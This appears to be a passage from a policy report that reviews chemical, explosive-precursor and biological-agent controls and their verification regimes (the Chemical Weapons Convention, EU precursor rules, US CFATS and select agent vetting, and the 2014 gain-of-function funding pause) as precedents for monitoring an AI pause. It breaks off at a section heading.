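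Some monitoring shrank as the need for it fell. In Britain, inspectors made eight visits to former weapons factories in 1997, and they stopped checking converted ones in 2014. Visits to makers of unlisted organic chemicals started in 2003 and have since become the most common kind. The original treaty had provided for these visits, so their expansion was not function creep. The number of British organisations declaring these chemicals has halved since 1997. The reporting rules did not loosen, so the fall is probably due to the industry shrinking.

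### Destroyed stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of existing weapons. WFUNA puts the declared stockpiles at 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, and Roper welcomed the result on Britain's behalf in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*. Members had ten years to finish, or fifteen in exceptional cases, so the work ended more than a decade late. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, because the United States had decided to destroy its weapons anyway, as Rotunda pointed out. But inspectors could confirm to every other member that the weapons were gone.

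Syria is the clearest failure. It joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the stockpile it declared. But President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). Inspectors had suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete. By May 2026 they had raised 26 problems with it and resolved only seven (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

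The scale of the deception became clearer after Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then declared 42 aerial bombs and destroyed them in August, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

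The Russian case exposed a different weakness. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, in the English city of Salisbury, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but that July the poison killed Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

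Rotunda had warned in 1998 that Soviet chemists had designed these agents to fall outside the schedules. He was right that this left a gap in monitoring, and members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019. He also suggested that Russia could go on making them under the treaty, which was wrong because the ban covers any chemical intended as a weapon. Some poisons are still not on the schedules. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with one of them, the frog toxin epibatidine, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

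### Whether closer inspection would have caught the violators

More visits to ordinary factories would probably not have helped prevent these failures. Routine inspections test whether declared sites match their declarations, and both governments had hidden what they did not declare. In Syria, inspectors noticed the gaps from 2014 onwards, but the government did not cooperate and nobody could compel it to. In 2017 Russia, Assad's ally, used its veto in the UN Security Council to end a joint investigation into who was responsible for the attacks.

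The lack of challenge inspections is a more plausible explanation. The OPCW cannot order one itself. When allegations of chemical attacks arose in Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's director-general told members that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". A government that requests an inspection risks retaliation, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected governments not to waste a challenge on a declared plant already open to routine visits. None of this explains why no government used one against undeclared military sites, where a surprise visit would have been most useful.

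Even very intrusive inspections can miss a lot. UN inspectors had extraordinary access to Iraq after its defeat in 1991, yet Rotunda notes that they learned of important parts of its chemical and biological programmes only after a senior official defected. The recent discoveries in Syria also depended heavily on former weapons experts and captured files. In August 2025 such experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a scrapyard, even though the new government was cooperating. Protecting informants and reaching sites quickly might therefore achieve more than monitoring more companies.

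The treaty is good evidence that banning a widespread dual-use technology does not require watching everyone who could use it. Its members kept the burden low by concentrating on large quantities and visiting a small random sample of plants. That approach suits chemical warfare because an army needs tonnes of gas, but it means accepting some risk of small violations, such as the one in Salisbury. An AI pause could copy the approach if dangerous systems needed enormous numbers of chips. If a small group could build one with ordinary equipment, inspections that reliably caught only large violations would not be enough.

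## Controls on explosive ingredients and chemical plants, 2001 to 2026

A terrorist needs far less material for a bomb than an army needs for chemical warfare, and many bomb ingredients have everyday uses on farms, in gardens and at home. Governments that tightened controls on these ingredients after September 2001 therefore had to decide how to treat ordinary shoppers. They tried bans, licences, registers of buyers and reports of suspicious purchases. Because all of these were aimed at much the same danger, they make a good case for comparing how much information each type of control records.

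### Europe's restrictions on sales to the public

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) argued for a common European rule. Seven member states had reported 515 failed, foiled or completed terrorist attacks in 2008, and attackers used homemade explosives more often than any other means. In many of the cases police investigated, terrorists had obtained the chemicals legally, or at least without stealing them. Researchers posing as customers in eight countries found that in some of them anyone could buy potent chemicals without being questioned, while in others the public could not buy them at all.

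The Commission considered a total ban on sales to the public, a ban on internet sales, and a ban only above a set concentration. It also considered combining a concentration limit with licences, reports of suspicious purchases, or a register of every buyer's identity that the police could consult.

The first regulation, adopted in 2013, barred the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, but countries could make exceptions through licences or registration. Britain, then an EU member, chose licences. The UK government (2014) considered a ban but preferred to let people keep buying the chemicals, and one of its aims was to limit the burden on legitimate users. The resulting scheme covered seven chemicals (UK government, 2018).

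The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced these rules because they had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". It removed the registration option, so each country must now choose between a ban and licensing. It also ended licensing for four chemicals on the grounds that the public had no legitimate use for them. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a ban in 16 of the 27 member states and some form of licensing in eight. For Austria, Germany and Spain, it names only the relevant law.

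### What sellers record about each buyer

In a country with a ban, a private person cannot lawfully buy a restricted chemical above the limit, so there is no lawful purchase to record. They can buy a weaker version without showing identification.

In a country with licences, that person must first apply to the authorities for one. Officials consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, and how it will be stored. They also check for criminal convictions anywhere in the European Union. A licence lasts at most three years. At each purchase, the seller checks the buyer's identity and writes the amount on the licence. The seller must keep this information for 18 months and show it to inspectors or police on request. The regulation does not require inspectors or police to suspect the buyer of anything before they ask.

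Both systems exempt people who need a chemical for their work, including part-time farmers. To qualify, a buyer must give proof of identity, the name and address of the business, its tax or registration number if it has one, and the intended use. The seller also keeps these details for 18 months, so even a ban creates records about some buyers. If a customer's purchases do not change much, the seller can skip the questions for up to a year.

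The duty to report suspicious transactions covers more products, including weaker versions of the restricted chemicals and a second list of chemicals that anyone may buy. A seller must notify a national contact point, usually the police, within 24 hours of deciding that a purchase or attempted purchase is suspicious, and identify the customer if possible. The duty creates no record of ordinary customers. But the warning signs include paying with large amounts of cash and being unwilling to show identification, so people can attract suspicion by protecting their privacy.

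Online marketplaces must also look for suspicious purchases. The European Union specified that this should not amount to "a general monitoring obligation". That limit may be hard to keep, since a marketplace can hardly recognise an unusual purchase without examining some ordinary ones.

### The National Academies' comparison of four strategies

The United States considered similar choices without adopting a national system for shops. In August 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commissioned a study to help it write rules on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have misused, as Chemical Facility Security News (2017) reported. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) compared four strategies for sales to non-commercial buyers:

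- a ban
- a licence, possibly with a background check
- a registry, in which buyers would show identification and sign
- no new restriction, but more training, outreach and reporting

The committee judged the strategies by how well they would keep chemicals from attackers, how much useful information they would give the authorities, and how much they would burden legitimate trade and use. It ranked the first three strategies on individual costs and benefits but lacked the data to quantify them. It compared capabilities, such as the ability to trace a purchase, and did not try to estimate how many bombings or deaths each strategy would prevent.

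No strategy was best overall. A stricter rule might keep more chemicals from attackers, but it might also disrupt trade more and push attackers towards other materials. Preliminary evidence from Europe suggested that bans, licences and registries had reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents, with some harm to industry and users. The committee asked DHS for a more rigorous analysis before it made any decision.

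The study is less helpful on surveillance. Privacy was not one of its three objectives, and the committee counted information about buyers as a benefit because it could help an investigation. The committee also paired the ban, the licence and the registry with the same supporting measures, including transaction records, and assumed that commercial buyers would have to prove their status under all three. It did list discriminatory profiling among the uncertainties, since shop assistants who have to decide which customers are suspicious may judge them by their appearance.

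### The register of fertiliser buyers that never opened

In 2007, Congress required DHS to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, and in 2011 the department proposed checking them against the government's terrorist watchlist. It never completed the rule, so the national register was never created.

The National Academies concluded that a scheme covering ammonium nitrate alone could not adequately reduce the threat, because attackers could switch to other chemicals. In Northern Ireland, the Provisional IRA had responded to controls on individual chemicals by changing its tactics, and it continued to cause as much damage. Methamphetamine makers had adapted similarly. A complete American register would therefore have recorded many farmers' purchases with doubtful benefit to security.

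The committee recommended controlling several chemicals at once, focusing on shops and online sellers. This supports part of the critics' argument, because a rule that covers more substitutes usually affects more innocent buyers. Even broad precursor rules would leave much of the threat in place, because most bomb incidents in the United States involved commercially made explosives, powders or fireworks materials, and terrorists can also attack with knives, guns or vehicles.

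### A ban, a licence and a reporting duty compared

The European rules combine these designs, but their requirements are distinct enough to compare:

| | Ban on public sale | Licence for the public | Reporting duty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom did the authorities watch?** | Sellers and professional buyers | Sellers, professional buyers and private licence holders | Sellers, and customers who seemed suspicious |
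| **What did they record?** | Professional buyers' identity, business and intended use | The same, plus private buyers' applications, background checks and purchases | The customer's identity if known, and the reasons for suspicion |
| **What suspicion did they need?** | None | None | Reasonable grounds, in the seller's judgement |
| **Who held the records, and who could reuse them?** | Sellers; inspectors and police could ask for them | Sellers and the licensing authority; inspectors and police could ask for sellers' records | National contact points, usually police |
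| **Did the monitoring shrink?** | No: sellers must still identify professional buyers | Partly: licensing ended for four chemicals | No: it now covers online marketplaces |
| **Did the rule achieve its aim?** | Fewer chemicals on the market; effect on attacks unknown | The same evidence, which does not separate licences from bans | Unknown |

There is little evidence on whether the extra records kept under licensing make anyone safer. Attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, after the first regulation took effect, but nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. In November 2025 the European Commission was still evaluating the 2019 regulation and had not published the results. The public cannot judge the effect of the records without figures on reports, licences and the cases they helped solve.

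Comparing countries may not answer the question either, because attacks are rare and buyers can cross borders. The Basque separatist group ETA, for example, hid large quantities of precursors in France and Portugal. But in 2010 the European Commission had no clear evidence that terrorists were choosing where to buy based on differences in national rules.

### Whether a ban can be less intrusive than a licence

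One might expect a flat ban to need less surveillance than regulated access, because it leaves no lawful buyers to record. The European rules mostly fit this expectation. Sellers must keep the same records on professional buyers whether private purchases are banned or licensed, but licensing also creates files on private buyers. As with cold medicine, letting more people buy a product meant keeping more records about them.

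A reporting duty alone is less intrusive than the ban because it creates no file on professional or private customers unless a seller becomes suspicious. But it also does the least to stop a careful attacker, who can prepare a plausible explanation and pay by card.

A ban also restricts people more than a licence does. Someone with a lawful hobby may lose the use of a product, and would perhaps rather give up some privacy for a licence than stop. The European ban reduces this loss by leaving weaker products on sale, which the European Union considered good enough for most household purposes. Without good substitutes, more people would have a reason to break the rule, and the police might turn to informants and wiretaps, as they did for illegal drugs.

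The European ban also covers possession and use, which inspectors cannot check by visiting shops. Searching homes for banned chemicals would be much more intrusive than checking a seller's records. The regulation leaves each country to give its inspectors the necessary investigative powers, so how much the ban intrudes on privacy depends partly on national law.

Governments can test whether shops comply without recording real customers. In some European countries, officials pose as shoppers and try to buy a restricted chemical, then tell the shop how it did. The National Academies found that these visits were used more to educate retailers than to punish them, but the visits can also support enforcement.

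An AI pause could similarly distinguish between public and professional buyers. A ban on selling large clusters of advanced chips to anyone would leave no lawful purchases to record. If the ban exempted approved research, sellers or officials would have to check who qualified, much as European shops check whether a buyer is a farmer.

### Vetting chemical workers, and the lapse of 2023

American controls concentrated on places that stored dangerous chemicals in bulk. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The program covered over 300 chemicals, and sites that held more than a set amount of any of them had to report their holdings. By 2023 the department had classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical sites as high-risk. Those sites had to write security plans and accept inspections.

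They also had to check workers and unescorted visitors for links to terrorism. From December 2015 the riskiest sites could send names and dates of birth to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, which checked them against the watchlist. The requirement extended to all high-risk sites in July 2019. Sites could also rely on workers' existing federal security credentials.

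According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, the programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. It cost CISA about $500,000 a year, which comes to roughly $300,000 per match. A match meant the government already linked the person to terrorism, but it did not prove that the person was planning an attack. The programme checked far fewer people than the millions who sign for cold medicine, but the check was more serious because it could affect whether someone was allowed into a workplace.

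The programme depended on a law that Congress had to renew. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 26 July 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul had objected. He argued that such regulations favour big businesses by making it harder for new companies to compete, Quartz reported. The programme's authority expired on 28 July, and CISA stopped inspections, vetting and enforcement.

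Before the lapse, CISA inspected about 160 sites a month and found security gaps in more than a third of its inspections. Murray (2023), who led chemical security at CISA, estimated in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that companies decided on access for some 36,000 employees without a watchlist check in the first four months after the lapse. Murray thought the agency would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist in that time if the checks had continued. This estimate is reasonable, since that many checks would produce about one match at the programme's past rate, but it is weak evidence of how likely an attack was.

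Congress had not revived CFATS by September 2026. Companies now decide how much security they need, and CISA cannot require them to report their chemicals or fix weaknesses. Nobody knows how far their security has declined. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors can readily review.

The lapse is a clear exception to the idea that surveillance only grows. An expiry date ended the vetting of half a million people even though the agency in charge and nearly the whole House wanted it to continue. The vetting did not end because the danger had passed or a review had found it failing. An expiry date could just as easily end monitoring that a ban needed.

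Some of the demand to restore the checks comes from the companies that had to carry them out. The industry groups and six companies that GAO interviewed saw the loss of vetting as their most serious security problem, because they cannot search the watchlist themselves. GAO recommended a voluntary version of the vetting, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy, compliance and resource concerns. Privacy may not have been the deciding factor, since active CISA staff supporting chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

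## Restrictions on dangerous germs, 1996 to 2014

Controls on chemicals usually exempt small quantities, but that doesn't work for bacteria and viruses, because a person with the right skills can grow a large supply from one vial. American rules on dangerous germs therefore focus on who has access to these germs. They subject scientists to more intrusive checks than the watchlist checks chemical workers faced, and they have not lapsed. The international ban on biological weapons, by contrast, has no inspectors.

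### From mail-order plague to a national register

In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. He had training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, and he used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The supplier shipped the vials but became suspicious when he called to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from having them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that devised the first rules, tells this story in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

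Congress adopted the committee's framework in an April 1996 law, which created a list of dangerous germs and toxins known as select agents. From April 1997 any laboratory that shipped or received one had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but a laboratory that only kept its existing stock did not. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, causing 22 infections and five deaths. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the exemption for existing stock had probably left the CDC's list incomplete.

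Two more laws followed. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred certain people from handling select agents:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and users of illegal drugs
- people in the country illegally
- people with a past commitment to a mental institution, or a similar legal ruling
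- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents

Most of these categories match the ones in federal gun law, so Congress does not seem to have designed them to identify dangerous scientists. The last category bars people for their nationality alone.

The second law, passed in June 2002, required laboratories to register even if they only possessed a select agent. To register, a laboratory must list its germs, its rooms, its planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate and usually again every three years, and they can come unannounced. Each worker submits fingerprints and other details for a "security risk assessment", in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that would bar the person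 from access. The laboratory must also keep an inventory, obtain approval for each transfer and immediately report any theft, loss or release.

*Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley) reports that the CDC expected the rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. But at the end of 2012 the register covered just over 400 facilities and about 13,000 people. By the end of 2024 it covered 230 facilities and 8,902 people, according to the latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which the CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

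In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and rejected 18 people. Seven of them were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. Four appealed and all four lost. None of the published reasons was a suspected link to terrorism. The programme rejects people far more often than the chemical checks found a match, mainly because it has many more grounds for rejection.

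### Watching workers after the anthrax letters

In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, as the sender of the letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Research Council later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, checking criminal records was not enough, because Ivins had worked lawfully with anthrax for years before and after the attacks.

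President Obama ordered stricter rules in 2010 for the agents that pose the greatest risk, now called Tier 1. Since 2012, laboratories that hold them have had to assess each worker's suitability both before and after granting access. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* calls for ways for workers to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues. One of its examples of an insider threat is a legitimate worker who misuses a germ after a major life event. The rules do not specifically require employers to track medication or illness, but the Program's *FAQ* allows them to include such tracking in the health programme that Tier 1 workers must join.

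For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) asked scientists, safety officers and companies how the restrictions worked in practice. Background checks and suitability assessments could cost more than $2,000 a person, and some institutions added an annual review by a psychiatrist. Officials at several universities said researchers found the assessments intrusive. The officials had not seen anyone drop out to avoid the assessments, but thought resentment of the programme's "big brother" nature contributed to some decisions to leave the field.

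Employers responded by vetting fewer people. Some moved Tier 1 germs into separate rooms so that fewer workers would need access, and some stopped hiring foreigners, whose clearance could take much longer than the one to a few months typical for Americans. Public health and veterinary laboratories often could not separate their staff because everyone shared the same space. Several gave up their registration, which left fewer laboratories ready to work on an outbreak. Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to tell how common any of this was.

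Germany, by contrast, did not pass a new biosecurity law after the 2001 attacks. It relied on health and safety laws dating back to 1900, which require scientists who work with dangerous germs to have certain qualifications and a state licence. Morse notes that most countries have never had to respond to bioterrorism. The American vetting is therefore hard to call an unavoidable result of restricting germs. But it was more than part of a general growth in surveillance, because a restricted germ had killed people and the main suspect had authorised access, and a government that wants to stop such a person has to learn something about the people it authorises.

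### What the rules cost research

In 2010 Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used publication records to measure the effect of the 2001 and 2002 laws. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, left out papers that the rules would not affect, such as reviews, and compared the totals with federal research funding. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover. The last column here follows from their figures:

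| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthrax** | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| **Ebola** | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| ***Klebsiella* (unregulated)** | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, which was not regulated, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen as much as it did for *Klebsiella* without the laws, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

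Even that remainder probably overstates how much the laws hindered research, because a comparison with one unregulated bacterium cannot correct for all the other changes in research funding. Funding for biodefence surged after the attacks, and the study did not account for changes in the kind of research this money supported. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories are expensive and yield few papers. Morse also points out that universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants.

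Several harms critics had predicted did not appear. The number of papers rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had come to dominate research. New researchers entered the field, although many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

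Scientists complained mostly about delay and paperwork. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Army virologist Lisa Hensley said that clearance to enter a top-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure laboratory, partly because the Army had added its own rules. In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40% reported spending research money on security upgrades, and over 20% thought the rules affected their collaborations.

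But in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these germs, and they rated the FBI's records check as the most effective part of the system. People who had already left the field might have answered differently. Many respondents also feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers, and two prosecutions had given them some reason to.

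### The Butler and Kurtz prosecutions

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to the campus. Butler then signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI, mishandling plague samples and defrauding the university over fees for clinical trials. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most of the plague charges, but convicted him on 47 counts. Forty-four of these concerned money, and the other three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence and with a misleading label. He received a two-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

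In *The Worry of Biohacking*, Zimmer (2009) calls the ordeal of Steve Kurtz "Kafkaesque". Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used biology in his exhibitions. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment in the house and the police called the FBI. Agents detained him, searched his home and investigated him under the biological weapons law. His bacteria were harmless and not on the select agent list. Prosecutors instead charged him and Robert Ferrell, the geneticist who had obtained the bacteria for him, with mail and wire fraud over an order worth $256. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a minor offence in 2007. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008 because the indictment, even if true, did not describe a crime.

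Laboratory monitoring uncovered neither suspect. Butler reported the missing vials himself, and Kurtz came to the FBI's attention through an emergency call. Fear of bioterrorism brought in investigators, who then pursued suspicions about money or purchases. That is function creep in the use of investigative powers, although the evidence on the money charges against Butler convinced a jury. Butler's case may also have weakened the rules, which depend on scientists to report losses promptly. Researchers who saw him go to prison after reporting a loss may delay reporting their own.

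A third case tested the new laws more directly. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that he faced prison and large fines, and was left with a record that could hurt his chances of a military career.

### The FBI and amateur biologists

By the late 2000s hobbyists were setting up community laboratories where members of the public could do simple genetic engineering. Most never handled select agents, so they had no duty to register. The FBI chose to get to know them rather than treat them as it had treated Kurtz. Its agents visited community laboratories, sponsored iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, and paid for amateurs to attend a conference in California in 2012. They asked the amateurs to contact a local FBI coordinator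 if they noticed anything suspicious. Edward You, the agent who led much of this work, says in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the bureau became interested when such laboratories first became common.

Amateurs with a worried neighbour could call an agent who already understood their equipment, and the FBI gained contacts who were likely to notice a dangerous newcomer before it did. Nobody had to register or hand over records. A biosecurity researcher who worked with the amateurs told Motherboard that agents had been willing to discuss why the bureau was so interested. She also warned that no "triggering event", such as an outbreak that led police to suspect biologists, had yet tested the relationship.

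The arrangement was also a form of monitoring, since it encouraged people to report on one another to an agency that could prosecute them. It collected far less information than the select agent programme does, but it had weaker public safeguards. Congress specified who must register as a select agent user and what would disqualify them, but no comparable law governed what an FBI agent could record after a friendly visit. The FBI has not published figures on the reports it received, so nobody outside the bureau can tell whether the arrangement was mostly education or intelligence gathering.

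### The failed talks on biological weapons inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It now has 189 members but no independent body to check on them, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Members have agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but the agreement is not legally binding, and many governments do not file reports.

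From 1995 members negotiated a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made random visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations, with managed access to protect secrets, as in chemical plants. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, objecting that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without making cheats much easier to catch. In December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never recovered.

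The American objection about cheating had some force. A plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see how easily a terrorist or hostile state could do the same. The project supported the claim that small plants are easy to hide. But inspectors might have asked about biodefence work like this, so the government had a reason to keep them out besides protecting drug companies.

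Members set up a new working group in December 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI-based verification system. On 7 December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group, which was meeting in Geneva, that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

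### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union shows how badly a ban without inspections can fail. It signed the convention in 1972 and soon expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this, but the treaty's only formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the real cause in 1992.

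Inspections might have helped. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four of the organisation's sites. Their hosts concealed a great deal, but the experts saw test chambers that made little sense for medical research, and a worker told one of them that the laboratory was studying smallpox. Routine visits in the 1970s could have raised similar suspicions. But the experts knew where to look because of the defector, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to them. Inspectors in Syria also had suspicions for years that they could not resolve.

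A treaty with inspections was also probably unattainable in 1972, because Soviet leaders refused intrusive inspections of any kind. The alternative may have been no treaty. Soviet refusal was no longer an obstacle by 2001, so the rejected protocol is the stronger example of the world giving up compliance to protect secrecy.

Rejecting the protocol did little for the privacy of ordinary scientists, because it would mainly have exposed the secrets of governments and companies. Three months after turning it down, the United States began building a domestic system much more intrusive for the individuals it covers. In 2024 the select agent programme carried out 196 inspections in one country, nearly as many as the 200 industry inspections the OPCW planned for the whole world. The protocol and the domestic system address different dangers, since vetting laboratory workers cannot stop a government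 that wants biological weapons.

### The domestic rules and the treaty compared

| | US select agent rules | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom did the authorities watch?** | Registered laboratories and everyone with access to listed germs | Governments, if they chose to report |
| **What did they record?** | Identities, fingerprints, background checks, stocks and transfers; for Tier 1, also behaviour | Laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks |
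| **What suspicion did they need?** | None | None for reports; a suspected breach for a complaint |
| **Who held the records, and who could reuse them?** | Employers, a national database and the FBI, which could share applicants' details under broad terms | Member governments |
| **Did the monitoring shrink?** | Fewer people, but deeper and more frequent checks | There were no inspections to reduce |
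| **Did the rule achieve its aim?** | No thefts reported in 2004–2010 or in 2024; effect on attacks unknown | Not in the Soviet Union |

The number of people on the American register fell by about a third between 2012 and 2024. Some laboratories left because compliance cost too much, so the decline does not show that the government decided it needed less monitoring. The people who stayed were monitored more, since their FBI checks now expire after three years instead of five.

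The lack of reported thefts is encouraging but weak evidence, because thefts were rare before the rules too, and a register can miss forgotten stock. In July 2014 a government scientist found decades-old vials of smallpox in an unregistered storeroom near Washington, one of several mishaps that preceded a pause in funding for some virus research that year. Many select agents also occur in nature, so a skilled person could collect them without entering a laboratory. In 2013 two Americans separately mailed President Obama ricin they had made from castor beans, which anyone can buy.

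Vetting works best where the dangerous material is hard to get elsewhere, as with smallpox. If only a few companies could build the most advanced AI systems, a pause might likewise rely on vetting thousands of their employees instead of the public, though those employees could face questions about their health, finances and friends.

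## Research pauses and DNA order screening, 2014 to 2026

The select agent rules govern who may handle dangerous germs, but they restrict only a few of the experiments those people may do. In October 2014 the US government tried to halt one kind of experiment by refusing to fund it. This funding pause is the closest precedent for an AI pause, because it stopped research that many scientists considered dangerous while officials worked out permanent rules. Separate controls apply to companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether a customer is buying part of a dangerous virus.

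### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives a germ a new or stronger ability, often so that scientists can learn how it might evolve in nature. Most of this research is uncontroversial, but a dispute began when two groups of scientists engineered H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work in 2012. Laboratory mishaps in 2014 made officials doubt that even the best laboratories were safe enough for these experiments, although the mishaps did not involve them.

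On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for certain work on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The pause covered any project that officials could reasonably expect to make these viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. Scientists could still study natural strains, isolated genes and computer models. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

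The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the lead scientists asking them to assess their own work. Research under government contracts stopped, but scientists who already had grants were only asked to stop. In the end, 21 projects were paused, and 10 of them later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

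Officials at first read the pause's definition broadly and stopped more projects than it covered, according to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by a federal advisory board. KBIA (2014) reported that one flu researcher had been ordered to stop work that included tracking circulating flu strains. MERS researchers complained that they were losing the chance to develop a small animal model during an outbreak. That November, the government clarified that flu surveillance should continue.

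Officials had planned to finish within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a permanent review for experiments that might create a pandemic virus. Under the new rules, a panel would ask whether the risks were justified and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, called this "just a way of regularizing the process". Critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright objected that the rules did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

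### How officials checked compliance

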